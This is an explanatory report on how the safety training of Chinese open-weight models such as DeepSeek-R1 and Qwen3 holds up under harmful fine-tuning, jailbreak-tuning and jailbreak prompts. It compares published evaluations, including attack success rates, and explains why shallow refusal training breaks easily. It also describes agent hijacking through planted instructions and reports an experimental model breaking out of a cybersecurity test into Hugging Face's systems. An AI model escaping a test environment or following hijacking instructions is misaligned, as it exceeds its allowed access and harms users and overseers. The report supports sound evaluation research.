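# Safety evaluations of Chinese open-weight language models under fine-tuning and jailbreak attacks

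## Open-weight models and the attacks on their safety training

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers set during training. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and sell access to the answers. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download, run and change the models. People often loosely call these models "open source", but developers seldom publish the training data or code as well. Many of the strongest open-weight models now come from China, so researchers and government institutes have begun to test how well these models' safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests, withstands attempts to defeat it.

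Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly in *Beyond DeepSeek*. Four of them matter most for the safety evaluations: DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou; Alibaba, the technology company that makes Qwen; Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, which makes GLM; and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi. Their licences have grown more permissive. Alibaba restricted some versions of Qwen 2.5 to research in 2024, but Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025, have standard software licences that allow broad use, modification and redistribution.

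It is hard to say how widely people use these models, because nobody can track what happens to a downloaded copy. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights. By March 2026, it had counted 1.15 billion cumulative downloads of Chinese models, including 942 million of Qwen, and 723 million of American models. Of the new derivatives (fine-tuned or otherwise adapted versions) in February 2026, 70% were based on Chinese models. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because automated pipelines inflate them and a firm that copies a model once to its own servers counts only once, however much it uses the model. Hugging Face (2026) gives Chinese models a smaller share, 41% of the past year's downloads across its whole platform. Chinese models also account for much of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace through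 which developers reach many companies' models. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that six of the nine busiest models in the week to 22 November were Chinese, and that these six handled about 111 of the platform's 210 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) puts the Chinese share of requests at about 48% in early October. OpenRouter's figures cover only its own traffic and are no guide to the world market.

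Calling a model "Chinese" is a simplification. Lambert and Brand classify models by the headquarters of the organisation that released them, which they call an imperfect proxy. Many Chinese laboratories started by building on Llama, the open-weight family of the American company Meta. Developers outside China now also build on Chinese models. Global Times' *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (2026) cites a South Korean think tank's count, in which 49.3% of the models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August had a Chinese base. A model's lineage is more informative than its nationality. Lineage covers the model's developer, its base model, its later training, and any other model whose outputs it learned from. Training on another model's outputs is known as distillation.

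### How a model comes to refuse

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This model has no particular tendency to refuse requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the base versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, which gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of them, respectively. The safety-trained versions gave harmful answers to 0% and 2.1%.

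Two kinds of training usually produce that difference. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals. In preference-based training, it becomes more likely to give the responses that raters prefer, which for harmful requests are refusals. The resulting refusals mostly begin with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat, the safety-trained version, opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful instructions, and the corresponding Gemma model opened with "I am unable" on 96.7%.

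Refusal of this kind is a model-level safeguard, because it is built into the weights and is copied with them. A company that serves a model from its own computers can add system-level safeguards, such as filters that screen requests and answers, account monitoring, and customer identity checks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that once the weights are public, anyone running the model can effortlessly switch off a filter shipped with it, and no company sees the requests or can close an account. The developer also can't withdraw the model. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version, but it can't do the same with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b.

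How the tester accessed the model therefore matters when interpreting an evaluation. A test of downloaded weights measures only the model's own safeguards, while a test through a developer's app or API may also measure filters that do not apply to someone running the weights directly. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, interviewed in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026), argues that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including the permissions it receives when it acts as an agent. Whoever deploys an open-weight model builds that system, so testing the weights alone reveals little about it.

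### Jailbreaks and weight attacks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. It doesn't change the weights, and anyone who can prompt the model can try one. Open and closed models are both vulnerable, but the operator of a closed model can log the attempt, block the account and patch the weakness. Someone who runs a model on their own hardware also controls how it generates text, so they can write the opening words of its answer, or generate many answers and keep one that complies. Agent hijacking is a related attack on models that use tools. The attacker hides malicious instructions in a web page or an email to get the model to act against the interests of its user, who may have asked for nothing harmful.

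Weight attacks change the model itself. Harmful fine-tuning trains a released model further on data chosen to make it comply with harmful requests. Jailbreak-tuning is a variant that trains the model to respond to a particular jailbreak. Abliteration edits the weights directly to suppress refusal, without further training.

Anyone with the weights, some technical skill and rented hardware can mount such an attack. An attacker doesn't always need the weights, because several vendors of closed models have offered fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the vendor trains the model on its own machines and returns access to the altered version. The vendor can inspect the data and refuse the job, so the customer has less freedom than someone with a downloaded copy, but attacks through such a service still succeeded in 2023. A person with no technical skill can download a copy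 that somebody else has altered. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have been fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

### One training objective for any data

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning starts from a model with weights $\theta$ and a dataset $D$ of pairs, each with a request $x$ and a chosen answer $y$. Training adjusts the weights so as to minimise the negative log-probability of the chosen answers:

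$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] \;=\; \min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $y$ after request $x$. The right-hand side splits this up by token, where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything in the answer before it. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum (using natural logarithms), and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training therefore acts most strongly on the tokens to which the model currently gives low probability.

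This expression is the same whatever the answers contain. Training on medical summaries produces a better summariser, and training on refusals produces a model that refuses, which is how the supervised part of safety training works. Fine-tuning on compliant answers to harmful requests uses the same computation with the opposite targets. No adjustment to the formula would make it work for medical summaries but not for harmful answers, so whoever controls the data has to check the content, and for a downloaded model that is the user.

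Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that undoing safety training takes very little data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose weights Meta had published, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could access only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions based on uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate in the table is the share of answers that received a 5.

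| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Ordinary instruction data, first set | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Ordinary instruction data, second set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

(The starting values differ between rows because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model.)

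The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than twenty cents, and OpenAI's screening of training data did not stop it. Another set of ten examples, none of them overtly harmful, raised the same model's harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%. Unlike the publisher of open weights, a vendor can mix refusals into the customer's fine-tuning data. When the researchers added 100 refusals to the 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 23.0% instead of 91.8%, still well above its rate before fine-tuning.

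The lower half of the table is perhaps more worrying, because those users only wanted a better assistant and their fine-tuning weakened its refusals anyway. The researchers suggest that the model may forget its earlier training or that being helpful may conflict with being harmless, but their data do not show which explanation is right. Hugging Face counts more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen. If the effect carries over to newer models, some of those derivatives will refuse less often than the original even though nobody intended it, and the original's safety score will not apply to them.

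Yang and colleagues described the same weakness in 2023 under the name "Shadow Alignment", and Casper and colleagues cite both works in their survey of fine-tuning attacks. DeepSeek released R1, the model that drew the world's attention to Chinese open weights, in January 2025. By then the weakness had been in the literature for more than a year, and the best-known demonstrations were on American models, one of them closed. The fragility of safety training under fine-tuning is therefore not specific to Chinese models. Like-for-like tests are needed to determine whether Chinese models are more fragile than others.

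### Why so little training is enough

Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2024: safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. Suppose $h$ is a harmful answer and $h_1$ its first token. The probability of the whole answer is a product,

$$\pi_\theta(h \mid x) = \pi_\theta(h_1 \mid x)\times \pi_\theta(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

In the extreme case, safety training lowers the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The product is 0, so the model passes any test that consists only of harmful questions. But if an attacker supplies the first token of a harmful answer, the model is just as likely to continue it as it was before safety training.

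The usual training methods could easily produce this shortcut. People who write example refusals do not begin with half a harmful answer and then change course, so the examples contain no late refusals. Preference-based training scores the model on its own responses, and once nearly all of these open with an apology, training rarely covers cases where a harmful answer is already under way.

<br>

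The researchers made the base models, which had no safety training, begin their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for base Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for base Gemma-7B, so a few opening words reduced harmful answers almost as much as safety training does. The researchers also compared the base and safety-trained versions token by token along harmful answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. The two versions differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that.

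The hypothesis also predicts that any attack that gets a model past its opening refusal should succeed. Consistent with this, when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases, and with forty tokens it did so in 57.0%. Fine-tuning should also break the safety training quickly, because a refusing model gives the opening tokens of a compliant answer a very low probability, and the training objective changes the probabilities of such tokens most strongly. In a run on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within six weight updates, and the model's output probabilities changed most at the start of the answer.

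If shallowness is the cause, deeper training should help. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Attacks that supplied the first five tokens of the answer then succeeded 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. On one test set, the success rate of a jailbreak that appends an automatically optimised string to the request fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. The training helped much less against harmful fine-tuning, and the model remained vulnerable to it. Penalising changes to the first five tokens during fine-tuning worked better, holding the success rate of the 100-example attack on Llama to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under standard fine-tuning. But whoever fine-tunes the model has to agree to use the penalty, so a vendor can apply it in its own fine-tuning service but cannot impose it on people who run the weights on their own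 machines.

All of this rests on two small American models, neither of them a reasoning model like DeepSeek-R1, so applying it to current Chinese models is an assumption. Later work supports the general picture but complicates it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a staged form of safety training on three models. It suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly overall as a standard preference method, with much of the gain deep in the answer, and the models resisted supplied openings better. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of harmfulness in models' internal activations grow clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, although they show up mainly at special marker tokens that the researchers inserted into the text. This suggests that a shallowly trained model still carries information about harm late in an answer, but its safety training has failed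 to connect that information to what it writes.

Depth probably explains only part of why fine-tuning attacks work, as the weak result of the recovery examples suggests. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make this harder. Developers often report that their defences resist fine-tuning on thousands of harmful examples or more. As far as Casper and colleagues know, the best of these defences hold for only several hundred training steps when other teams attack them. They add that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

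### What the scores count

Evaluators report the outcome of these attacks in two main ways. The compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers, with or without an attack. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack obtains the harmful behaviour, as judged by the evaluator. In a test of 100 harmful requests, for example, a model might answer 4 when asked plainly, a compliance rate of 4%. If the evaluator then tries five different jailbreaks on every request, and 150 of the 500 attempts obtain a harmful answer, the attack success rate is 30%. If those 150 successes are spread over 80 of the requests, the same experiment also gives a compliance rate under attack of 80%, because an attacker who tries all five jailbreaks gets an answer to 80 of the 100 requests.

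Both rates also depend on which requests a benchmark lists as harmful. When an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026 and got into Hugging Face's systems, the company's investigators first tried commercial American models. Those models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the investigators used a Chinese open-weight model instead, as Hall recounts. A benchmark could easily score the answers they needed as safety failures.

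A high score after a weight attack shows that the model no longer refuses, but not that its harmful answers are usable. Fine-tuning can damage a model, and a damaged model may agree to everything but produce nonsense or instructions that would not work. A judge that looks mainly for willingness will count these answers as successful attacks. Damage can also lower the score, which could be mistaken for surviving safety training. In the 2023 experiments, longer fine-tuning on ordinary data did not keep raising the harmfulness rate. The researchers thought this was probably because overfitting had made all of the model's answers worse, including the harmful ones.

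An evaluator has to run ordinary tests of ability before and after the attack. Defences need the same check because, as Casper and colleagues note, models protected by methods that withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to lose much of their general knowledge and fluency. Developers seldom publish such tests for attacks on the weights. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

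## DeepSeek-R1 and closed models under the same fine-tuning attack

Within weeks of R1's release, outside researchers were fine-tuning DeepSeek's reasoning models to comply with harmful requests. In *Illusory Safety* (2025), Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at FAR.AI applied jailbreak-tuning to a DeepSeek model and to closed models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers fine-tune. They concluded that R1's safeguards were easy to remove, as were those of every other fine-tunable model they tried.

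The researchers fine-tuned R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training one of Meta's Llama models on the outputs of the 671-billion-parameter R1. They tested the full R1 only with jailbreak prompts, against which it seemed somewhat less robust than the other models. They planned to fine-tune it for a later paper, but that paper contains no DeepSeek model. Their statements about R1 under fine-tuning therefore rest on a distilled model with an American base. It would be surprising if the full R1 resisted the attack when so many other models failed, but neither publication tests this.

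The closed models were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest that each company offered for fine-tuning at the time, though Claude 3 Haiku was one of Anthropic's smaller models. A company can limit its exposure to this attack by not offering its best models for fine-tuning, but DeepSeek gave up that option for R1 when it published the weights.

### Scores before and after

The researchers used StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 60 harmful requests in six categories, including non-violent crimes such as fraud and cybercrime. Another language model checks whether the tested model refused and, if not, grades how specific and how convincing the answer is. A refusal scores 0, and an answer scores up to 1 depending on the grades.

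The harmfulness score is the average over all requests, not a compliance rate or an attack success rate. A score of 80% could come from a model that answers every request fairly well, or from one that answers four in five perfectly and refuses the rest. The researchers therefore report refusal separately.

Before fine-tuning, all four models refused almost every request. Gemini had the highest harmfulness score, at 6%, so the DeepSeek model did not start out refusing less than the closed models. After fine-tuning, all four scored above 80% and rarely refused.

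The researchers could not rely on the harmfulness score alone. One failed version of the attack produced a DeepSeek model with a harmfulness score above 93% and a refusal rate of 1.7%. By these measures, it was more successful than the version they finally reported. But when they read the model's answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning and that its answers had become much worse. They therefore read the answers from the reported version too, and found that these were typically detailed and that some still included reasoning.

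They also looked for requests that the model would refuse under every version of the attack. Across more than 30 versions, the model answered even the most-refused request seven times and the next most-refused one 15 times. It did not consistently refuse any kind of request in the benchmark.

This is decent evidence that the fine-tuned DeepSeek model still gave coherent answers. It is weaker evidence that an altered model is as capable as the original, because the researchers didn't test the fine-tuned model's general ability. Only some of its answers included the reasoning that had made R1 notable, so it may well have lost some ability on hard tasks.

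### How equal the attacks were

The attacks had the same general form but differed in almost every detail. The amount and mixture of training data depended on what each vendor's screening would let through:

| Model | Harmful training examples | Harmless examples | Screening of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 1,500 | 1,500 | None, as the researchers trained it themselves |
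| GPT-4o | 100 | The large majority | Yes |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100 | The large majority | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5,000 | None | None before training |

The jailbreaks also differed because, as the technical notes to *Illusory Safety* explain, the researchers picked a strong one for each model. The DeepSeek model learned a long text that steered its reasoning towards compliance, GPT-4o and Claude shared a much shorter one, and Gemini learned to respond to a string of unrelated words. The researchers could change anything about the DeepSeek model's training, but they had to fine-tune the closed models through the vendors' services and mostly used the default settings.

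None of this undermines the finding that every model was vulnerable. One successful attack is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, and it makes sense to fit the attack to the target, as a real attacker would. The unequal attacks also can't explain the results for GPT-4o and Claude, which exceeded 80% even though both models received far fewer harmful examples than the DeepSeek model.

The study can't show which model was easiest to break, so it offers very little evidence about whether DeepSeek's safety training was weaker than OpenAI's. The researchers fine-tuned the DeepSeek model on 1,500 examples, but they did not look for the smallest attack that would work on each model, so it may have needed fewer. Every model also scored close to the top of the scale after the attack, which hides any real difference in resistance.

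### A more even test of the closed models

The full paper, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen et al., 2025), followed in July 2025. It tested nine closed models from the same three American companies, though cost limited the tests on two of them. In the main experiments, the researchers trained every model on 100 harmful examples, mixed with the same proportion of harmless text. They also compared ten combinations of training and prompting to separate the effect of the harmful examples from that of the jailbreak.

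The strongest attacks trained models on jailbreaks that put their helpfulness in conflict with their safety training. These attacks reached harmfulness scores of 0.8 or more and came close to the maximum on nearly every model. Training on harmful examples alone was much less effective. GPT-4o scored about 0.35 after this training, and at least 0.7 when the researchers added a harmless style instruction to the same examples and to the test requests.

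Exploratory runs on GPT-4, with a smaller share of harmful data, show the same effect in more detail:

| What accompanied the harmful examples | Refusal | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8% | 0.03 |
| A trigger phrase unrelated to safety | 67.9% | 0.22 |
| A jailbreak | 52.1% | 0.36 |
| A neutral instruction about the kind of answer wanted | 39.2% | 0.46 |

The last row is surprising because the neutral instruction is not a jailbreak and contains no improper request, yet it beat the jailbreak in these runs and again when the researchers trained for longer. In February the FAR.AI team had suggested that jailbreak-tuning works by concentrating the training on one weak point in a model's safety. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the effect of a phrase that has no obvious connection to safety. By July Murphy and colleagues acknowledged that they had no complete explanation,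 and noted that such phrases did not help consistently on the smaller open-weight models they tried.

In a side experiment, the researchers trained two Gemini models separately on the diluted data and on harmful examples only, which was possible because Google's service did not screen training data. Undiluted data raised the harmfulness of Gemini 1.5 Flash by around 50 percentage points, but that of the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash by only 10 to 20, probably because 2.0 Flash was already near the top of the scale. In the February comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro had received undiluted data while GPT-4o and Claude had not. If 1.5 Pro behaves like 1.5 Flash, it would have scored much lower on the mixture that GPT-4o received, and the four models' scores would have been less similar.

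The Gemini result is also part of the paper's evidence that newer models may be more vulnerable than older ones. The researchers found this pattern in several cases but do not present it as a rule. A possible reason is that more capable models learn any behaviour, including harmful behaviour, faster from a few examples, but the experiments were not designed to test that.

The only Chinese model in the July paper is the small Qwen3-8B. The researchers tested it alongside Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, varying the share of harmful data, the learning rate and the length of training. All the attacks had little effect with very light training and worked about equally well with heavy training. In between, jailbreak-tuning did the most damage on both models. Ten harmful examples could be enough to remove refusal almost entirely, while fine-tuning on harmless data alone had a limited effect. The researchers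 switched off Qwen3's reasoning to match the other models, so the results do not cover the model with reasoning on.

The July paper also includes the ability test missing in February, but only for four OpenAI models. Each model answered 570 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects. GPT-4.1 mini got worse after every kind of fine-tuning, while the other three stayed close to their original scores after jailbreak-tuning. With so few questions, a loss of two or three points would be hard to detect, but a severe loss would have been visible. MMLU does not measure whether a model can help with a serious crime, and StrongREJECT does not check whether an answer is correct. The researchers regard better tests of harmful ability as an unsolved problem.

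Fine-tuning a closed model cost about $50 on average and took between one and a half and four hours. Fine-tuning one of the small open-weight models took about 15 minutes on data-centre hardware. Both cost very little, so price hardly distinguishes open from closed models here.

### A smaller DeepSeek model and its reasoning

In *The dark deep side of DeepSeek*, Xu, Gardiner and Belguith (2025) of the University of Bristol looked more closely at how fine-tuning affects a model's reasoning. Like the FAR.AI team, they used a distilled model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by training Llama-3.1-8B on about 800,000 examples from R1. They compared it with Mistral-7B, a model of similar size from the French company Mistral that does not produce a chain of reasoning before it answers. They fine-tuned both on the same 240 harmful examples, without a jailbreak, then tested each with 100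 harmful requests that they had checked were not in the training data.

The attack success rate rose from 2% to 96% for the DeepSeek model and from 8% to 78% for Mistral. The researchers first used a language model to judge the answers, but it missed many harmful ones, so they read all the answers themselves.

Before fine-tuning, the DeepSeek model appeared safer than Mistral by only six requests in a hundred, which could be chance. Afterwards it appeared more dangerous, by too much to be chance, but this difference may have little to do with safety training. Xu and colleagues attribute Mistral's 78% mainly to its misunderstanding some of the harder questions, which often made its answers irrelevant. They also discarded answers in which the reasoning model had misunderstood the question. If they did not do the same for Mistral, the comparison inflates the DeepSeek model's attack success rate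 relative to Mistral's. In either case, Mistral's safeguards had failed whenever it tried to help with a harmful request, even if its answer was irrelevant.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning either, because the two models differ in base model and in all their later training. The ordinary safety-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B would have been a closer match, but even that comparison would not have shown how distillation from R1 had changed the model's refusals. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) suggests that distillation may have weakened the larger Llama model's safety training.

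The study's description of the models' reasoning is probably its most useful part. Before fine-tuning, the DeepSeek model usually recognised a harmful request within the first steps, and sometimes it began working on the request and then reversed course. Its visible reasoning sometimes included harmful details even when it refused in the final answer. After fine-tuning, the model seldom mentioned safety in its reasoning, and when it did, it overrode the concern in later steps. In some cases it gave itself a professional role, such as biomedical researcher, and reasoned its way to a more detailed answer.

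Fine-tuning had therefore changed more than the opening words of an answer. The training that removes refusal can also stop a model from reconsidering, even though a long chain of reasoning gives it many chances to do so. The evidence comes from one small model and the researchers' own reading of its outputs, and they call their findings preliminary.

### What a closed vendor can change afterwards

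In January 2024, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI warned that fine-tuning services were bringing the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. The FAR.AI experiments support this for early 2025, but the vendor of a closed model can still respond once an attack becomes known.

Vendors had already stopped one set of fine-tuning attacks. Murphy and colleagues found that the attacks from 2023, including the one with ten examples on GPT-3.5 Turbo, no longer worked against the services of 2025. In February the FAR.AI team had also said that a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped its attack on the closed models, and complained that developers barely seemed to be trying. The team did not expect such a filter to stop a more sophisticated attacker.

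Some services now check both the training data and the fine-tuned model. Microsoft screens training data on its Azure cloud and rejects the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. It then tests the trained model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI's *Safety checks* also mentions tests on all fine-tuned models. These checks can change without notice. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer reported that a model had failed OpenAI's tests after training on a dataset that had previously passed. A reply attributed the failure to a fault that OpenAI had since fixed. Results obtained through a closed service therefore depend on when the test was run, though one anecdote does not establish how often they change.

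OpenAI has since begun to close its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used the service lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers will be unable to start new training from 6 January 2027. OpenAI gives no reason for the closure, so there are no grounds for calling it a response to the attacks. Until then, OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists only GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions as available for training. Customers can keep running models they have already fine-tuned, which would include any that OpenAI's checks failed to catch, until OpenAI retires the underlying model.

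AWS has withdrawn Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku from its Oregon region, where customers could first fine-tune the model. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic’s Claude 3 Haiku model in Amazon Bedrock* announced the service there and described it as the only fully managed way to fine-tune a Claude model. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, the model entered "legacy" status in the region on 10 March 2026, which rules out new fine-tuning, and AWS withdrew it on 10 September. Google has kept its service, and Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* still explains how customers can train Gemini models on their own data.

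AWS also hosts DeepSeek-R1 but will stop in March 2027. Downloaded copies will stay in use, with only the safeguards in their weights. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that TAR and SEAM, two defences meant to make such safeguards survive fine-tuning, remain vulnerable to even simple variations of the attack.

### What prompts alone would have missed

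On StrongREJECT's plain requests alone, the four models gave little cause for concern in February 2025. The low initial scores accurately described the models as released, but did not measure how easy the models were to change.

Adding jailbreak prompts to the test narrows the gap but does not close it. In July, Murphy and colleagues tried several strong published jailbreaks on models they had not fine-tuned. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored below 0.6 and the others below 0.5, compared with 0.8 or more for the strongest jailbreak-tuning. A patient attacker would do better, because some of these jailbreaks are meant for repeated use and the researchers made only one attempt per request. They also found that jailbreaks that worked better as prompts tended to work better in fine-tuning. If that holds up with more data, a prompt test could help predict which fine-tuning attacks will be worst, but it would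 still not measure how severe they are.

Testing with prompts can also make an altered model look safe. When the researchers trained GPT-4 on harmful examples that contained a jailbreak and then asked harmful questions without it, the training made little difference to the answers. The harmful behavior depended on having the jailbreak in the prompt. A user who downloads a modified copy of an open-weight model and tries a few plainly harmful questions could therefore get refusals and wrongly conclude that the safety training is intact. A vendor testing a customer's model could miss the change for the same reason.

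The FAR.AI researchers want developers to test every fine-tunable model, open or closed, before and after safety training, and to assess its risks as if it would help with any request as well as it can. On that view, the risk from a model like R1 depends mainly on how much help it could give once it stops refusing, which the benchmarks in these studies were not built to measure.

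## DeepSeek models under jailbreak prompts, from R1 to V4 Pro

Jailbreaks test a model's safety training as the developer released it. Outside teams have published jailbreak tests of DeepSeek's models since January 2025, when R1 came out. By May 2026 they were testing V4 Pro, a much stronger model. The tests used different attacks, requests and comparison models, so their results can't be directly compared over time.

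### Fifty requests to R1

On 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1's release, Cisco published a test of the model that it had run with the University of Pennsylvania. The test found a 100% attack success rate, and Fortune (2025) reported that R1 had "failed every single test". Cisco's team came from Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm the company had bought the year before.

The researchers drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public benchmark of 400 harmful requests in areas such as cybercrime and misinformation. For each request, they ran a program that searches for a jailbreak. They set the models' temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to 0 to make the results reproducible. Software detected refusals, and people helped verify the jailbreaks. The assessment cost less than $50.

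Cisco's success rate is the share of requests for which the program found at least one working jailbreak. The 100% rate therefore means that the program found a jailbreak for every request in the sample, but R1 may still have refused some attempts. Cisco gave no baseline for the same requests asked plainly, so the test can't show how much of the result was due to the jailbreaks.

R1 was much easier to jailbreak than o1 or Claude, but some of the other models tested did almost as badly. SecurityWeek lists five comparison models: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Capacity, the attack succeeded on 26% of requests for o1 and 36% for Claude. Futurism reports 96% for Llama, the other open-weight model in the test. That is 48 of 50 requests, compared with all 50 for R1, a difference that could easily be chance.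 Readers commenting on Cisco's post noticed that GPT-4o had not done much better either, and one put ChatGPT's rate at 86%.

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods (reinforcement learning, chain-of-thought self-evaluation and distillation) may have compromised R1's safety. Its results offer little support for this. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, resisted the attack better than Claude did. Llama 3.1, which is not a reasoning model, did almost as badly as R1. Distillation, as Cisco describes it, produced smaller models from R1, so it is hard to see how it could have weakened R1 itself. One commenter proposed a simpler explanation, that DeepSeek had put little or no emphasis on safety. Cisco compared only finished models, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

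Cisco also sells software that tests and protects AI models, and it recommends in its post that companies use third-party guardrails. It had a commercial reason to publish an alarming result, although the American models Llama and GPT-4o also scored poorly.

### The US government's comparison

Eight months later the US government published a broader evaluation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the Department of Commerce. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on 30 September 2025, summarises the results for three DeepSeek models: R1, its May 2025 revision R1-0528, and V3.1, released in August. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks covering both ability and security.

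Under a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. A model could not have mistaken these requests for legitimate research. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so the newer V3.1 did no better.

Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that, with public jailbreaks, DeepSeek produced detailed harmful answers in 95 to 100% of tests, while the American models complied in 5 to 12%. Ticong doesn't say whether these ranges cover different models or different topics. R1-0528's 94% is just below the first range, so the two sets of figures probably measure slightly different things.

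The most informative comparison would be with gpt-oss, the only American model in the group with public weights. NIST's release gives no separate jailbreak figure for it and doesn't state whether the 8% average includes it. If it does, and if CAISI gave all four American models the same requests and weighted them equally, gpt-oss could have answered at most 32% of them, and that many only if the other three answered none. If Ticong's 5 to 12% is a range across models that include gpt-oss, the limit is 12%. Either limit would mean that an open-weight American model resisted this jailbreak far better than any of DeepSeek's, and that publishing weights doesn't by itself explain R1-0528's 94%.

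The way CAISI accessed the models may also have widened the gap. Ticong reports that CAISI ran the weights locally instead of using the vendors' APIs. This can be true only of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of the other three. In a later evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI queried the closed models through cloud services, with the vendors' filters switched on for the security tests, and hosted the Chinese models itself without adding filters. It warned that tests through the Chinese developers' own APIs might give different results.

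If CAISI did the same in 2025, the 8% partly reflects system-level safeguards, while the 94% reflects only what DeepSeek had trained into the weights. The comparison is reasonable for a company choosing between a hosted American model and a DeepSeek model on its own servers, but it would make the closed models' safety training look better than it is.

### Hijacked agents

The evaluation also covered agent hijacking. In a separate account of its methods, CAISI counts a hijacking as successful if the agent completes the attacker's task.

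Agents built on R1-0528 were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login credentials. NIST doesn't say whether "frontier" includes gpt-oss, so the comparison may be with closed models only.

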